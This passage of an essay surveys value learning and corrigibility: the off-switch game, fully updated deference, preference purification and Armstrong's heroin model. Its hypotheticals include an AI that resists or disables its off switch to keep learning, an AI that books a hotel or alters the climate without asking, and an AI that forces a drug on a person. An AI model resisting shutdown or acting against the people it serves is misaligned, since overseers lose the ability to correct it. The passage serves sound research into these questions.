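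Another option, also raised in the discussion of Demski's essay, is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament. Each reconstruction gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the AI works out what the delegates would agree on if they could trade votes. Delegates for the reconstruction on which Alice wants space could agree to keep the box of letters in return for clearing everything else. This allows compromises across many decisions, but the result depends on the rules of the negotiation, and nobody has an obviously correct set.

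The strictest rule is to maximise the lowest score under any candidate, like the worst-case planning in inverse reward design. Armstrong argues against it in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*. Suppose there are a trillion trillion variables, and the AI knows that it would be terrible for one of them to fall below zero, but not which one. Under the worst-case rule, the AI treats every variable as essential and will give up any amount of other value to avoid a negligible risk to one. Armstrong thinks anyone with a good reason for caution can write that reason into the candidates and average them. The average will include both the danger and how much other value is worth giving up to avoid it.

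This is right if people can say what they are worried about. One reader gave the counterexample of a minefield where an opponent has placed the mines to hit a vehicle. The driver should plan against the opponent's best strategy rather than treat every position as equally likely. An AI that searches hard for high scores faces a similar problem, because the search tends to find the places where its candidate reconstructions are wrong.

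### Asking instead of hedging

All these rules are ways of acting without knowing which candidate is right. Often the AI can simply find out. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that decides when this is worth the trouble. Their method, REVOIR, works on top of a language model and needs no extra training. At each turn it does the following:

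1. The language model writes several hypotheses about what the user wants, in ordinary language, and weights them by how well they fit the conversation.
2. It proposes several actions and scores each one against every hypothesis. The weighted average, minus the cost of the action, is the value of acting now.
3. It proposes several questions. For each, it picks a hypothesis at random according to the weights, simulates the user's answer, updates the weights and finds the best action afterwards. The average result, minus the cost of asking and answering, is the value of the question.
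4. It asks if the best question is worth more than the best action.

The method also allows for users who correct a mistake after the assistant has acted. Suppose Alice asks for "something nice for dinner", and the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that she means cake and a 40% chance that she means toast. The right food is worth 1 and the wrong food 0. Asking reveals which she means but subtracts 0.1, so asking is worth 0.9, while buying cake without asking is worth 0.6. But if Alice can swap the wrong food for the right one, and swapping subtracts 0.1, buying cake is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, and the assistant should buy it without asking. If swapping subtracts 0.5, buying cake is worth 0.8 and the assistant should ask.

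Many earlier systems choose the question with the highest expected information gain, which can lead to useless questions. An assistant may be completely unsure whether Alice would like a blue plate or a white one, so asking would remove a lot of uncertainty, but the answer wouldn't change what it buys.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ADAPT, a benchmark where an assistant plans household tasks for users with particular preferences. It satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6% better than an assistant that always asked. On a second benchmark, of ambiguous factual questions, it again did better than the alternatives while asking fewer questions. It correctly inferred that asking is often pointless when the user can correct the answer. Ordinary reasoning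 models did worse at this, and they asked fewer clarifying questions as they used more reasoning effort.

Language models simulated the users in these tests, though the researchers made sure the assistant's model of the user differed from the simulator. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, and it can consider only hypotheses the language model generates. If none of them mentions Alice's letters, no question about the letters will seem worth asking.

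### The off-switch game

Letting someone interrupt is also a way of asking. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied when a robot that is uncertain about a person's values would want to keep its off switch working. The robot has a plan that is worth U to the person, and it doesn't know U. It has three options:

- It can carry out the plan at once and prevent the person from stopping it, which is worth U.
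- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the plan and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

If the person knows U and allows the plan exactly when U is at least 0, waiting is never worse than the other options. It is strictly better if the robot thinks that U could be positive or negative. The amount gained by waiting is the smaller of two numbers:

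- P(U > 0) × the average value of U when it is positive
- P(U < 0) × the average loss when U is negative

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Russell in which an assistant called Rob might book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob proposes the booking instead, Alice accepts with probability 0.6, and the bookings she accepts are worth 30 on average, so proposing is worth 18. The gain of 8 comes from the bookings she refuses, which have probability 0.4 and would have been worth −20 on average. If Rob is more confident that the booking is good for Alice and thinks the range is −10 to 90, proposing is worth 40.5 and booking without asking is worth 40.

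The result depends on the robot treating the switch as evidence about U. If someone pressed the switch at random, or lightning tripped it, waiting would give the robot a mixture of U and 0, which can't be better than choosing the better of the two.

It also depends on how reliable the person is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. To study less extreme cases, they assume that the person follows the Boltzmann formula and that the robot's belief about U is normal, with mean μ and variance σ². Then

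gain from waiting = σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope is how quickly the person's probability of allowing the plan rises with U, and a correction is any decision that overrides the robot's best guess. Waiting is worth more when the robot is unsure and the person responds to what is at stake, and less when the robot already has a strong opinion and the person often overrules it.

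A simpler case shows the same trade-off. Suppose a robot's plan is worth either 1 or −1, and a person with β = 2 allows it with probability 0.88 if it is worth 1 and 0.12 if it is worth −1. If both values are equally likely, acting has an expected value of 0 and waiting for the person's decision has an expected value of 0.38. If the robot is 90% sure that the plan is good, acting is worth 0.80 and waiting 0.78, so it acts.

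Designers can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that knows nothing about what people want has no useful plans to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss from too much uncertainty grows with the number of plans the robot can choose from. They also caution that in their game, the person's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed from them, and then decide for itself.

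### When the AI has learned all it can

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), starts from this limitation in his Arbital essay *Problem of fully updated deference*. He asks whether uncertainty about values can make an AI *corrigible*, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off.

Suppose an AI considers three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, and gives each a probability of one third. No single outcome is close to the best for all of them. The AI also believes that people know which one is right and would pursue it reasonably well themselves. It begins to optimise mainly U₁ and sees its programmers walking towards the off switch. It concludes that U₁ is wrong and gives U₂ and U₃ 50% each. The table shows how its options might look, on a scale where 100 is the best result the AI could achieve:

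| Option | If U₂ is right | If U₃ is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimise the mixture of U₂ and U₃ now | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Let people switch it off and pursue their own values | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Avoid being switched off, learn which is right, then optimise that | 95 | 95 | 95 |

If the AI had only the first two options, it would let people switch it off. They are worse at optimising than the AI, but they know what to aim for, so allowing shutdown scores 60 and the alternative scores 40. The third option scores higher still, so an AI that expects to eventually understand people's values has a reason to resist shutdown now.

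Designers can't easily remove the third option without also removing the AI's reason to defer. The AI defers only because it thinks that what people do depends on which function is right, and if so, it can learn about the function by watching them. If designers made it believe that watching people would teach it nothing about its goal, it would have no reason to think they had special knowledge worth deferring to. It would learn what it could from other sources and then act on the average of the functions it still thought possible, as though that average had always been its fixed goal.

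Yudkowsky's deeper worry is about the utility function an AI would settle on once it had all the evidence. If that function is far from what people value, the AI will resist attempts to change it, just as it would if people had given it that function to begin with. An AI that can predict where its beliefs will end up may behave this way long before it has all the evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the dispute between MIRI and Russell's group at Berkeley, and imagines an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour that is, but learning about colours will never make it question the paperclips.

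Defenders of uncertainty reply that the argument contains two separate problems, a misspecified prior and faulty reasoning. In the three-function example, the AI resists shutdown because it expects 95 instead of 60. If one of its candidate functions really is what people value, and its expectations are accurate, then people would lose 35 points by their own standards if they switched it off, so they should want it to stay on. The outcome is bad only if the AI gave the true values a probability of zero at the start or reasons badly. On this view, fully updated deference is another name for a misspecified prior, and faulty reasoning harms every approach to alignment. The defenders admit that training may favour AI systems that act effectively over ones with accurate beliefs.

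Others accept this analysis but think it leaves out the reason people wanted an off switch. Researchers hoped corrigibility would let them avoid the hardest part of the project, which is writing down a prior and an observation model that lead to the right values after unlimited evidence. This is hard because people make systematic mistakes that no one knows how to model fully. If uncertainty makes an AI corrigible only when researchers have already solved this problem, it doesn't help in the case they were worried about, where the problem is unsolved. These critics also doubt that not knowing what people want is the main danger, because even a fairly limited AI would know that people don't want it to kill them.

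Both sides therefore accept the mathematical point that uncertainty stops producing deference once the AI expects to learn as much without people's permission as with it. They also agree that this is harmless if the prior is good enough. They disagree about whether it is reasonable to assume a good prior when judging the method, and about how soon the problem would arise. Russell's side hopes that cognitive science can improve fast enough to give each generation of AI a good enough model of people, and some critics agree that uncertainty could be useful as a stopgap.

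### Deference can fail before the AI has learned anything

Neth argues that the off-switch result is fragile even if the AI has no other source of evidence. In the hotel example where the booking is worth between −10 and 90, suppose that Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε. She might mishear the question, or deceive herself about what she wants. Rob then books when she likes the hotel and says so, which is worth 45 on average, and also when she dislikes it but accepts, which is worth −5:

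value of deferring = 0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

Booking without asking is worth 40, so Rob stops deferring once ε is above about 1.2%. If Rob were more confident that Alice wants the hotel, he would stop deferring at an even smaller chance of a misleading answer.

Rob still has no reason to avoid hearing her answer. With ε = 2%, deferring is worth 39.7, but listening and then deciding is worth 40, because Rob will book the hotel whatever she says. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared deference to the principle that free information never makes a rational agent worse off. Neth points out that this principle gives the AI a reason to listen to her answer, but not to obey it.

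The reason to listen depends on a principle whose proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Designers might prefer an AI that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, but such an AI sometimes does better by its own standards if it refuses information that could mislead it. Exact Bayesian updating also takes too much computation in general, so a realistic AI should allow for the possibility that it will update wrongly. Neth has shown that allowing for this can also make it rational to refuse free information.

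Neth agrees that Rob is right not to defer to someone who often gives the wrong answer, provided Rob's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to keep people safe when they can't write down the correct reward function, and writing down the correct prior is presumably just as hard. This is close to the critics' reply about fully updated deference, except that Yudkowsky's AI resists because it expects to learn more later, while Rob ignores Alice because of what it already believes. Collecting better evidence before acting might help Rob, but it wouldn't help an AI whose final conclusion is wrong.

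The failure looks mild with Neth's numbers, since Rob gains less than one point by booking without asking. The stakes are higher in another of Russell's examples, where an AI's plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. If the AI is confident enough that people would accept this, it may go ahead without asking them.

### Making shutdown a separate requirement

Several recent proposals for getting an AI to accept shutdown don't rely only on uncertainty about values. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the uncertainty but adds other elements. It models shutdown as a special case of an assistance game, in which the command works like an emergency stop and its value doesn't depend on the task. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to convert a given goal into one that allows updates, so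 that the AI neither prevents nor causes its own shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the AI a small set of separate utilities, including a penalty for any first move that permanently removes future options, and proves that they are enough in a version of the off-switch game where neither side sees everything.

An AI that treated shutdown as a fully separate requirement would stop even if its posterior strongly implied that people were making a mistake. That is useful when the posterior is wrong, but the car with the toddler would also stop. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the problem relative to a set of circumstances in which the AI shouldn't try to prevent shutdown requests. Other behaviour may be better outside those circumstances. The paper also drops the usual rule that an AI must never encourage its own shutdown, since an AI whose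 actions would lead to a catastrophe arguably should. Specifying the circumstances is probably easier than specifying everything people value, but designers still have to judge when a person's order is a better guide than the AI's own reconstruction of what the person wants.

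## Whether there is one set of values to reconstruct

An AI can misjudge what a person wants only if there is something they want. Most of the methods so far treat Alice's reward function as a fact that the AI doesn't know yet. That is one of three claims about what the evidence shows:

1. Alice has one true set of values, and the evidence reveals it.
2. She has several sets of values, which conflict or change over time.
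3. Her values are partly made by the process that elicits them, such as the questions the AI asks.

A person may have settled values on some matters and not on others. Alice, for example, may have settled views about her father's letters and none about which brand of bread to buy.

Suppose the AI assigns 50% probability to hypothesis A, that cake is better for her, and 50% to hypothesis C, that toast is better for her but she gives in to temptation. Under each hypothesis, the better food is worth 1 and the other 0.

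If Alice has one true set of values, the best reconstruction is the one that matches it, and the 50% is the chance that a hypothesis is true. Buying either food has an expected value of 0.5, and asking a question whose answer revealed the true hypothesis would raise this to 1.

If Alice has several sets of values, she may sincerely prefer cake in the evening and toast in the morning. The best reconstruction then describes both preferences and when she has each, though the AI can still be unsure whether its description is accurate. Neither preference is the single true one, so asking which one is true has no value. If the AI gives each preference a weight of 50%, it is deciding how much each should count, and no observation can show that the weight is wrong.

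If asking Alice about her values partly creates them, she may have had no preference until the AI asked, and she might have answered differently if it had mentioned toast first. The AI can estimate how likely she is to give each answer under each wording, but it also needs a standard for good ways of asking before it can call one of those answers the best reconstruction.

When Wei Dai asked whether Armstrong's mixtures of reward functions would ever settle on one, Armstrong replied that some "fuzziness" would remain even if the AI knew everything about the universe, logic and human brains. An AI that sorts acceptable worlds from unacceptable ones has to draw boundaries that people have never drawn, and Armstrong doubts that any Bayesian framework describes this well.

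### Reading preferences from choices

In older economic theories, people choose things because they prefer them. *Revealed preference* theory starts from the choices instead. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that this theory treats a preference ordering as a formal summary of what someone chooses, and defines consistency without reference to motives.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen examined the link between choice and preference in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside those choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

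Suppose Alice takes a slice of cake at a party when two are left, but takes nothing when only one is left. An observer who records her options as "cake" and "nothing" will conclude that she contradicts herself. If she thinks it rude to take the last slice, her choices are consistent. An AI could add "last slice" to its list of features, but it would need a reason to think that this feature matters to her and that the colour of the plate doesn't. Sen's argument is therefore compatible with inferring values from choices, as long as the AI also uses assumptions from elsewhere, like the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann found necessary.

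### The rational agent inside

Many behavioural economists accept that people's choices contain errors and try to correct for those errors. They ask what someone would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control, and treat the answer as the person's true preference. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this *preference purification*. This approach closely resembles separating a reward function from a flawed planner.

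Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that correcting choices for error to recover a person's true preferences treats the person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to think such an agent exists. They focus on cases where two choices conflict and nothing shows which is the error. In one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Receiving the mug first is a poor reason to value it twice as much, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

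In another experiment, workers chose a snack, such as an apple or a Mars bar, for delivery a week later. They chose unhealthy snacks more often in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier. Their hunger when choosing has little to do with what they should eat the following week, but this doesn't settle whether the apple or the Mars bar is the right choice.

Infante and colleagues then imagine removing every error. Joe picks cream cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner is like Joe, except that he has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and all the information there is. He knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. Unless there is a correct formula for weighing health against enjoyment, he may not be able to rank the two by reasoning. He still feels drawn to whichever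 is at the front, and he breaks no principle of reasoning by taking it. If someone insisted that a rational agent must have a complete ranking, SuperReasoner would have to make one up, and it would reveal little about Joe.

This is a good argument that some choices have no true preference behind them, but it doesn't show that all choices lack one. Infante and colleagues accept that people who buy the same energy on a more expensive tariff are making a mistake, because the options can be ranked by price regardless of what anyone thinks of them.

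*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by appealing to *structural rationality*, which concerns how a person's attitudes fit together and doesn't require a perfect reasoner inside their head. This answers the psychological objection, but structural rationality may not identify a single set of preferences, since Joe's attitudes might fit together equally well whether he ranks cake or fruit first.

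Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest aim, which they call *regularisation*. Suppose a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about health risks. The doctor can adjust the answers until they fit a standard model of decision-making, without claiming that the patient had the adjusted preferences all along. Similarly, an economist whose model gives each job seeker one home has to pick an address for people who have two. An AI could likewise treat its reconstruction of Alice as a working model that it should be ready to abandon.

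### Mistakes by the person's own standards

Purification has better support where people recognise that they chose wrongly. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested how often this happens. They first asked people whether they wanted certain rules to make choices for them, such as a rule that gives someone A rather than C if they choose A over B and B over C. About 85% wanted such rules, and only about 10% wanted deliberately unappealing rules that reversed them.

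The participants then chose between lotteries and often broke the rules they had endorsed. When Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them the conflicts, the participants changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13%, and left the conflict as it was in just over a third.

If Alice sees that two of her decisions conflict and withdraws one, an AI doesn't need a theory of inner agents to treat that one as a mistake. However, how often people do this seems to depend on the experiment. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, left out the unappealing rules, since these may have made the others look better by comparison. They also let people revise all the relevant choices, and showed what both lotteries would pay in each situation. Here is one of their pairs:

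| Probability | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but Lottery 1 gives a 62% chance of at least €9 and Lottery 2 only 58%. According to a rule called *first-order stochastic dominance*, everyone should choose Lottery 1. But there is a 20% chance that Lottery 1 pays nothing when Lottery 2 would have paid €30, and someone might choose Lottery 2 to avoid regretting their choice in that case.

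Among the violations that Herweg and colleagues could clearly interpret, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes. For three of the four rules they tested, significantly more people broke the rule on purpose than by mistake. The exception was dominance, the rule in this example. An AI that corrected every violation would therefore often overrule choices people had made on purpose.

Even when someone corrects a choice, they may be forming a preference rather than uncovering one. Leonard Savage, who developed a standard set of axioms for expected utility, once faced two choices:

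- $500,000 for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing
- an 11% chance of $500,000, or a 10% chance of $2.5 million

Savage was drawn to the certain $500,000 in the first case and the $2.5 million gamble in the second, a pair of choices his axioms don't allow. He then redescribed the options as a lottery with 100 tickets and noticed that 89 of the tickets made no difference to either choice. Both choices came down to whether he would swap $500,000 for a 10 in 11 chance of $2.5 million. He would not, so he changed his second choice and felt he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues reply that nothing shows that his reflections led to the uniquely correct answer. He had found a description in which he felt more confident, and another description might have led him to change the first choice instead.

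### The case against preferences as the target

Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most of the papers did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this approach *preferentist* and dispute each of its four premises:

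1. *People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences, which a utility function can represent.* Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people's errors are systematic and that some values have no common scale. Someone who must choose between severe poverty in a democracy and comfort in a country without political freedom may find neither option better, without finding them equal. More fundamentally, people construct preferences from reasons and from concepts such as health, honesty and beauty. If an AI doesn't know why Alice prefers toast, it can't reliably predict what she would want in a new situation.
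2. *Rational agents maximise expected utility, and AI systems should too.* They reply that an agent can be rational without ranking every pair of options. The theory also doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable, so someone who consistently pursued cruelty could meet all its requirements.
3. *An AI is aligned with one person if it satisfies that person's preferences as well as possible.* They think this can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are willing to trade quality against cost. It fails for an assistant that helps someone for years, because preferences depend on context and on other people, and they change. If Alice learns new facts, the AI can aim for what she would want if she were well informed. But if her values drift, or adapt to an addictive environment, her later preferences may be no better informed than her earlier ones.
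4. *An AI that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.* They reply that if most of the people rating answers don't notice some kind of discrimination, an AI trained on their pooled ratings will almost certainly cause harm. They also think that a single AI that optimised everyone's preferences would face an intractable planning problem and concentrate a dangerous amount of power.

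Experiments give some support to the objection to the first premise. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites two in which about half the participants made choices that standard models of rational preference don't allow. But this premise is the easiest to repair, since an AI can use a model of people that allows for biases or for options with no ranking. The objection to the third premise is harder to answer, because even a perfect record of what Alice wants at every moment of her life would not show which moment's wants the AI should serve.

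Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI should instead follow standards that suit its role and that everyone with a stake has negotiated and agreed on. For a general-purpose AI, they suggest the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows someone's preferences. It helps with hard choices without pretending to know which option is best, and it lets people's values change without manipulating them. It might refuse to help someone harm others.

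They argue that chatbot training already works partly like this, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than whether they want it for themselves. Their assistant would still need methods for inferring values to learn what each user prefers. But it would use the reconstruction as information about how to help, within limits set by its role, and would not simply maximise it.

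*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) agrees that preferences are the wrong target but objects to using negotiated standards instead. People can have coherent preferences that their community accepts and that still do great damage. If people with harmful values negotiate the standards, the standards may reflect those values. The paper therefore proposes a minimum standard that every AI system must meet, with wide room for differences above it. The objection to relying on agreement alone is fair, but people will disagree about the minimum too, and someone has to decide what it includes.

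### Values defined by a procedure

In Armstrong's research agenda, the AI instead constructs a person's values from incomplete and conflicting material. It identifies *partial preferences*, such as liking cake in the evening, and combines them into one utility function. *Full toy model for preference learning* illustrates the procedure with a simple agent whose preferences are contradictory and incomplete. The agent also has *meta-preferences*, or preferences about its own preferences.

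On this view, the right reconstruction is whatever a well-chosen procedure would produce. Probabilities then have a clear meaning again, even if Alice had no single set of values beforehand, because they describe the AI's uncertainty about what the procedure would produce. More evidence or computation can reduce that uncertainty.

However, choosing the procedure is then a moral decision. The Future of Life Institute notes in its summary of the agenda that people have to build in the right assumptions, definitions and method of synthesis. Suppose Alice prefers cake by 1 point in the evening and toast by 0.8 points in the morning, and wishes she were less easily tempted. From these same facts, a procedure that adds the two preferences puts cake ahead by 0.2, while one that uses her wish to halve the weight of the evening preference puts toast ahead by 0.3. The AI could ask Alice which procedure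 she prefers, but her answer would be more evidence, and the AI would need a rule for weighing it.

Armstrong could reply that every method involves a choice like this, even if it is only the assumption of Boltzmann rationality, and that the choice usually goes unstated. Writing the procedure down has the advantage of letting people examine and argue about it, but it doesn't make the choice correct.

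### A drug the person would come to want

Armstrong's *Heroin model* shows how much can depend on this choice. An AI can either force heroin on a person or leave them alone. If left alone, the person moderately avoids the drug. If forced to take it, they desperately seek more. The AI assumes that the person is rational and that their utility function is a fixed fact it can't influence.

At first, the AI has no information about how the person would behave. It assigns a 45% probability to a strong preference for avoiding heroin, under which forcing heroin on them is worth −2 and leaving them alone is worth 2. It assigns another 45% to a mild preference for avoiding it, with values of −1 and 1. Even if the remaining 10% all went to a strong liking for heroin, forcing it on them would have an expected value of −1.15 and leaving them alone would have an expected value of 1.15, so the AI leaves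 them alone.

Then the AI learns exactly what the person would do in each case. If the person is rational, only one of the AI's candidate utility functions fits, in which they strongly prefer heroin if the AI forces it on them and mildly prefer to avoid it otherwise. Forcing it now has a utility of 2 and leaving them alone has a utility of 1, so the AI forces it, and better predictions have made it behave worse. Further observation won't correct this, because a complicated enough utility function can make any behaviour look rational.

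In a discussion of the model, a commenter objected that behaviour doesn't show how the two outcomes compare. If the AI subtracted 1,000 from the utility of everything that follows a forced dose, it would still predict the same behaviour but would never force the drug. Armstrong agreed that the AI needs a way to compare the two cases on a common scale. He had treated desperately seeking the drug as a sign of high reward, but it could equally show how bad it is to go without. Another reader imagined a drug that only cures its own withdrawal symptoms. People who had taken it would want more, but nobody would benefit from starting.

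An AI can't avoid the problem by preventing every change in what people want. One reader pointed out that the model would have the same structure if the AI gave someone a sock and they then looked for another one. People also change their tastes on purpose, for example by practising an art to appreciate it better.

Suppose Alice refuses a drug now but would crave it after one dose. If she has one true set of values, an AI has to infer whether her refusal or her later craving is better evidence of it. The AI can give each possibility a probability, but it needs a normative assumption to favour the refusal. For example, it could assume that behaviour is poor evidence of someone's values after a drug has taken over their motivation.

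If Alice's values would differ before and after the dose, the AI should infer both sets and what causes the change, rather than average them as though they were competing hypotheses. If the drug is worth −1 by her present values and 2 by her later ones, weighting them equally gives an average of 0.5, so the AI would drug her. Using only her present values would prevent this, but it would also lead the AI to protect an addiction she already had. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate changes in values from illegitimate ones.

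If the AI's actions partly shape Alice's values, it can't count her later craving for the drug as evidence that giving it to her was right. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that people's preferences may be satisfied whether an AI respects their agency or shapes what they want. The AI would also have to infer which influences on her values Alice accepts. She might welcome a good argument or a month of piano lessons and still reject the drug. Her answer may depend partly on how the AI asks, but the AI should ask before the first dose, when the drug can't yet affect what she says.
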